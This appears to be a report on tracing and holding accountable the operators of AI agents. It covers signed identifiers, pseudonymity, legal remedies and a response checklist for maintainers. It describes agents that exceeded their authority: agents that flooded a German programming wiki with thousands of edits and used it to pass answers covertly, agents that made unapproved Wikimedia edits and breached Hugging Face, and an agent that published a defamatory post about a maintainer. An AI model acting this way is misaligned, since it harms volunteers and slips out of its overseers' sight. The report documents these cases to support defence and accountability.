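The simplest way for a project to make operators findable is to require every agent's profile to link to its operator's own account, as Wikipedia does for bots. Maintainers can then reject an openly automated account that lacks this link, but an operator can avoid the rule by presenting the agent as a person.

A contact address also has to reach a human. GitHub could ask each machine account's owner to confirm a separate address once a year, and could then forward serious complaints to it. Domain registrars similarly pass messages to a website's owner without revealing the owner's address. The maintainer would not learn who the operator was, but the operator could no longer claim that they hadn't been told about a complaint.

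In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running AI system an identifier linked to information about it, partly so that investigators would know whom to contact after an incident. A digital signature can verify such an identifier. The agent's software signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key that the operator has published. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone holding the secret key, which makes it hard for an impostor to frame another operator.

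A company can sign everything its agents send, and websites could then recognise or refuse that traffic. Signatures are less useful for identifying somebody who runs OpenClaw at home, because the agent can log in to GitHub through ordinary software without signing anything. If GitHub required signatures only from agents, the most troublesome operators could simply omit them.

Hosts and model providers also keep records that may identify an operator without any new scheme. GitHub may have an account's email address and the IP addresses it used, and a model provider usually has payment details. A provider that still has its logs could search them for the text of an attack. But if an operator switches between companies' models, as the matplotlib agent's operator did, one provider may have a record of the attack and another the instructions that led to it. An operator who runs an open-weight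 model on their own computer leaves no such record with a provider.

### Pseudonyms and mistaken identity

Many people contribute under pseudonyms for good reasons, such as fear of their government, an abusive former partner or an employer who dislikes their politics. Since 2023, contributors to the Linux kernel have needed "a known identity", which can be a pseudonym, instead of a real name.

A public register of real names would expose pseudonymous contributors who run agents, and dishonest operators could enter false names. Forwarding complaints through GitHub would protect pseudonyms better, because GitHub would reveal an operator's name only when the law required it. However, the people who most need anonymity may not trust any company to keep their details safe.

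Volunteers who try to identify an operator themselves can easily accuse the wrong person. Suppose clues about the operator's city, job and writing style fit only one in 100,000 GitHub users. Among 100 million users, the clues would fit 1,000 people, so a volunteer who stopped at the first match would almost certainly be wrong.

An agent's statement of who operates it, such as the one TomWikiAssist gave, is also poor evidence, because the agent may invent a name or give the name of someone it has read about.

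Shambaugh found clues to the location and demographic of the matplotlib agent's operator but decided not to publish them, because he did not think a witch hunt would be productive. One of his readers was less careful and suggested that comments under the post came from AI agents. Someone objected that there was no proof and called the accusation defamation.

### OpenAI's agents on DseWiki

A large company should be easier to hold responsible than an anonymous hobbyist, since it has an address, staff and a reputation to protect. But volunteers first have to discover that the company is involved. In 2026, two communities learned of OpenAI's involvement only months after its agents had apparently used their sites.

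DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers, run by Helmut Leitner in Graz, Austria. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that it had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 24 May, agents that OpenAI was running on timed research tasks started posting links there, and they used the wiki to share answers. A moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

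According to *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026), the moderator was deleting about 100 pages a day at the worst point, while the agents were adding about 400. The agents replaced the home page with lists of links nine times, and somebody restored it each time. They created about 4,584 pages, most of them on DseWiki, where people had written 2,640 pages since 2001. Deleting all the agents' pages at 100 a day would take more than six weeks.

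Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, but the published data contains 13,403 for that site. A figure of about 18,000 covers six wikis. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July.

The moderator had noticed the edits but did not publicly trace them to a company. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, Sydney Von Arx, head of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. They and two colleagues published their report on 4 September. The same day, Leitner announced that editors would need a password, which ended 25 years of open editing.

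Reuters, citing unnamed insiders, reported that OpenAI had known for weeks about its agents' use of the wiki. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers think OpenAI probably knew much earlier, because the edits stopped in June, soon after people or organisations linked to OpenAI's web addresses visited the wiki. If they are right, OpenAI knew more than ten weeks before the public did. It is unclear whether OpenAI had contacted Leitner privately.

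OpenAI first said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not reviewed, and disputed that the activity amounted to hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. It denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. On 5 September it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

OpenAI treated the edits as misalignment, meaning that its agents had failed to follow human intentions, rather than as a security incident. It argued that there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had signed such a standard, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The distinction also matters little to site owners, because the moderator had to delete the same pages and needed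 to know whom to contact whichever label OpenAI used.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behaviour. It also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The publication came 12 days after the Reuters story, so publicity probably hastened it. However, the framework is voluntary, and a public report doesn't help a wiki owner who never sees it.

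Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how outsiders kept finding more affected sites. Within five days they had identified at least 12, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026). One was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July. A teacher might delete 30 strange links without suspecting that they were part of anything larger.

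### What Wikimedia found

These reports prompted the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, to search its records. On 5 October it announced that it had found activity by agents it believed OpenAI had operated. Almost all of their edits were tests in sandboxes, which ordinary readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool and may have been malicious. Nobody had sought bot approval for any of the edits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

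The agents' traffic was a bigger burden than their edits. They sent millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts. The foundation said this "may have contributed" to a partial outage of that service in May. It found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data, although they had tried to misuse a note-taking tool.

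Wikimedia has security staff and detailed logs, yet it still complained that attributing the activity was difficult and took a lot of work. Its conclusion is also less certain than the one about DseWiki, because OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki case but did not reply when The Record asked about Wikimedia (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*). In an interview that day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

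According to Muncaster, Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to at least make their agents easy for non-profit sites to identify, so that the sites can choose how to deal with them. Signed requests would largely achieve this. With them, the moderator at DseWiki would have known on 2 June whose agents were responsible.

### What hosts and model providers can do

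OpenAI was far better placed than any wiki to trace where its agents had been. It later said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended agent activity. It had also notified six Australian government sites, according to Bot Mutiny. Searching the records is expensive, but emailing the owner of an affected site once it has been identified costs almost nothing. The email could give the dates, the account names and a contact person, which would help a volunteer more than a general report on misalignment.

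When a model provider's customer runs the agent, the provider can warn the customer or close their account. It could also forward a maintainer's complaint, as GitHub might, without revealing the customer's name. But a maintainer often can't tell which model an agent uses, and a customer who loses access can switch to another provider. Providers would also have to check complaints carefully, because someone could send false ones to get a rival's agent shut down.

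GitHub can act against an operator more effectively than a single project can. It can suspend an account across the whole site and look for other accounts that use the same contact details or internet connection. Residential proxies make such links harder to find, and several innocent people may share one internet address. A mistaken suspension would lock a legitimate contributor out of every project on the site, so GitHub needs a human to handle appeals.

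The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to accept reports of illegal content and tell the person who reported it what they decided. A maintainer can use this procedure without a lawyer. The Act doesn't require a host to remove a post that is unfair but legal, and small hosts outside the EU may ignore the report.

Reporting duties for AI companies mostly serve regulators. Nolan reports that providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported the DseWiki incident, but would not say when. A report to the AI Office doesn't necessarily reach a wiki owner in Graz. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the incident.

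The EU's AI Act also places duties on "deployers", who use an AI system under their own authority, but the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. A hobbyist who sends agents to open-source projects may therefore have no duties as a deployer.

### Defamation and unauthorised access

A maintainer attacked by an agent could sue for defamation. In the United States, they would generally have to show that the post made a false statement of fact about them to other people, that the publisher was at fault, and often that the post caused harm. Calling a maintainer insecure or prejudiced will usually count as opinion, but a made-up claim about something they did may not. Shambaugh says the post about him contained both kinds of claim.

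An agent can't be sued, so a maintainer could only sue the operator or a company. A court might find an operator negligent for letting an agent publish posts about real people that the operator hasn't read. But a maintainer who counts as a public figure would have to prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is difficult when the operator never read the post.

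Suing the companies is even harder. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects a host from liability for what its users post. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio presenter to embezzlement, partly because the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. An agent's public blog post can mislead many more readers, so the ruling is only a limited guide to such cases.

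A maintainer can sue an anonymous operator as "John Doe" and ask the court to order the host to identify them. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey court required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous author and to produce evidence for the claim before it would order disclosure. Other US courts apply similar tests, which protect critics from companies that want to unmask them but also add to a volunteer's legal costs. Forty hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour would cost the maintainer $12,000, and the account might turn out to have used a false name and a proxy.

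Laws against unauthorised access are poorly suited to most unwanted contributions, because a project that accepts pull requests from anyone has authorised strangers to send them. DseWiki likewise let anyone edit its pages. An operator who keeps returning under new accounts after being blocked and told in writing to stop has a weaker defence. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a US appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook's site after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it.

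A private lawsuit under the main US computer-crime law usually requires at least $5,000 in losses within a year. A volunteer who spent 50 hours on the clean-up would reach that amount at $100 an hour, but a court might not value unpaid time that way. The law also requires intent, which an operator may lack if the agent acted unprompted.

The legal case is stronger when an agent breaks into a private system. Bot Mutiny reports that a non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Senators from both parties have suggested making AI companies liable for damage their agents cause, according to Greig. Such a law could spare volunteers from proving intent, but they would still have to find out whose agent caused the damage.

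### If an agent attacks a maintainer

Nobody has tested a complete response procedure. The steps below combine what helped at matplotlib with evidence from related cases.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Save dated copies of the attack, the thread and the account's profile before replying. | Evidence from one case: researchers rebuilt DseWiki's deleted pages from its edit history. |
| 2. Ask another maintainer to handle the thread. | Judgement, supported by interviews about how harsh feedback affects people who maintain projects alone. |
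| 3. Block the account, and lock the thread if a crowd arrives. | Judgement. Matplotlib locked its thread but at first held off on a ban. |
| 4. Publish one short, factual account that links to the full discussion. | Weak evidence: the readers Shambaugh saw siding with the agent had mostly seen only its version. |
| 5. Ask the operator to stop the agent and remove the post, with a deadline. | Weak evidence: the matplotlib agent's account stopped posting after Shambaugh asked. |
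| 6. Report the attack to the site that hosts it and, if known, the model provider. Ask both to keep their records. | Judgement. |
| 7. Do not publish guesses about the operator's identity. | Judgement, based on the risk of accusing the wrong person. |
| 8. If the attack does serious harm, get legal advice early. | Law: the time limit for defamation claims is one year in England and in many US states. |

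The second maintainer can do most of this in an hour or two, using a template the project wrote in advance. They should not argue with the agent, since a reply may prompt another post. If the attack includes a threat or a home address, the person it names should contact the police and the host first and leave the public account of the attack until later, because publicity could spread the address.
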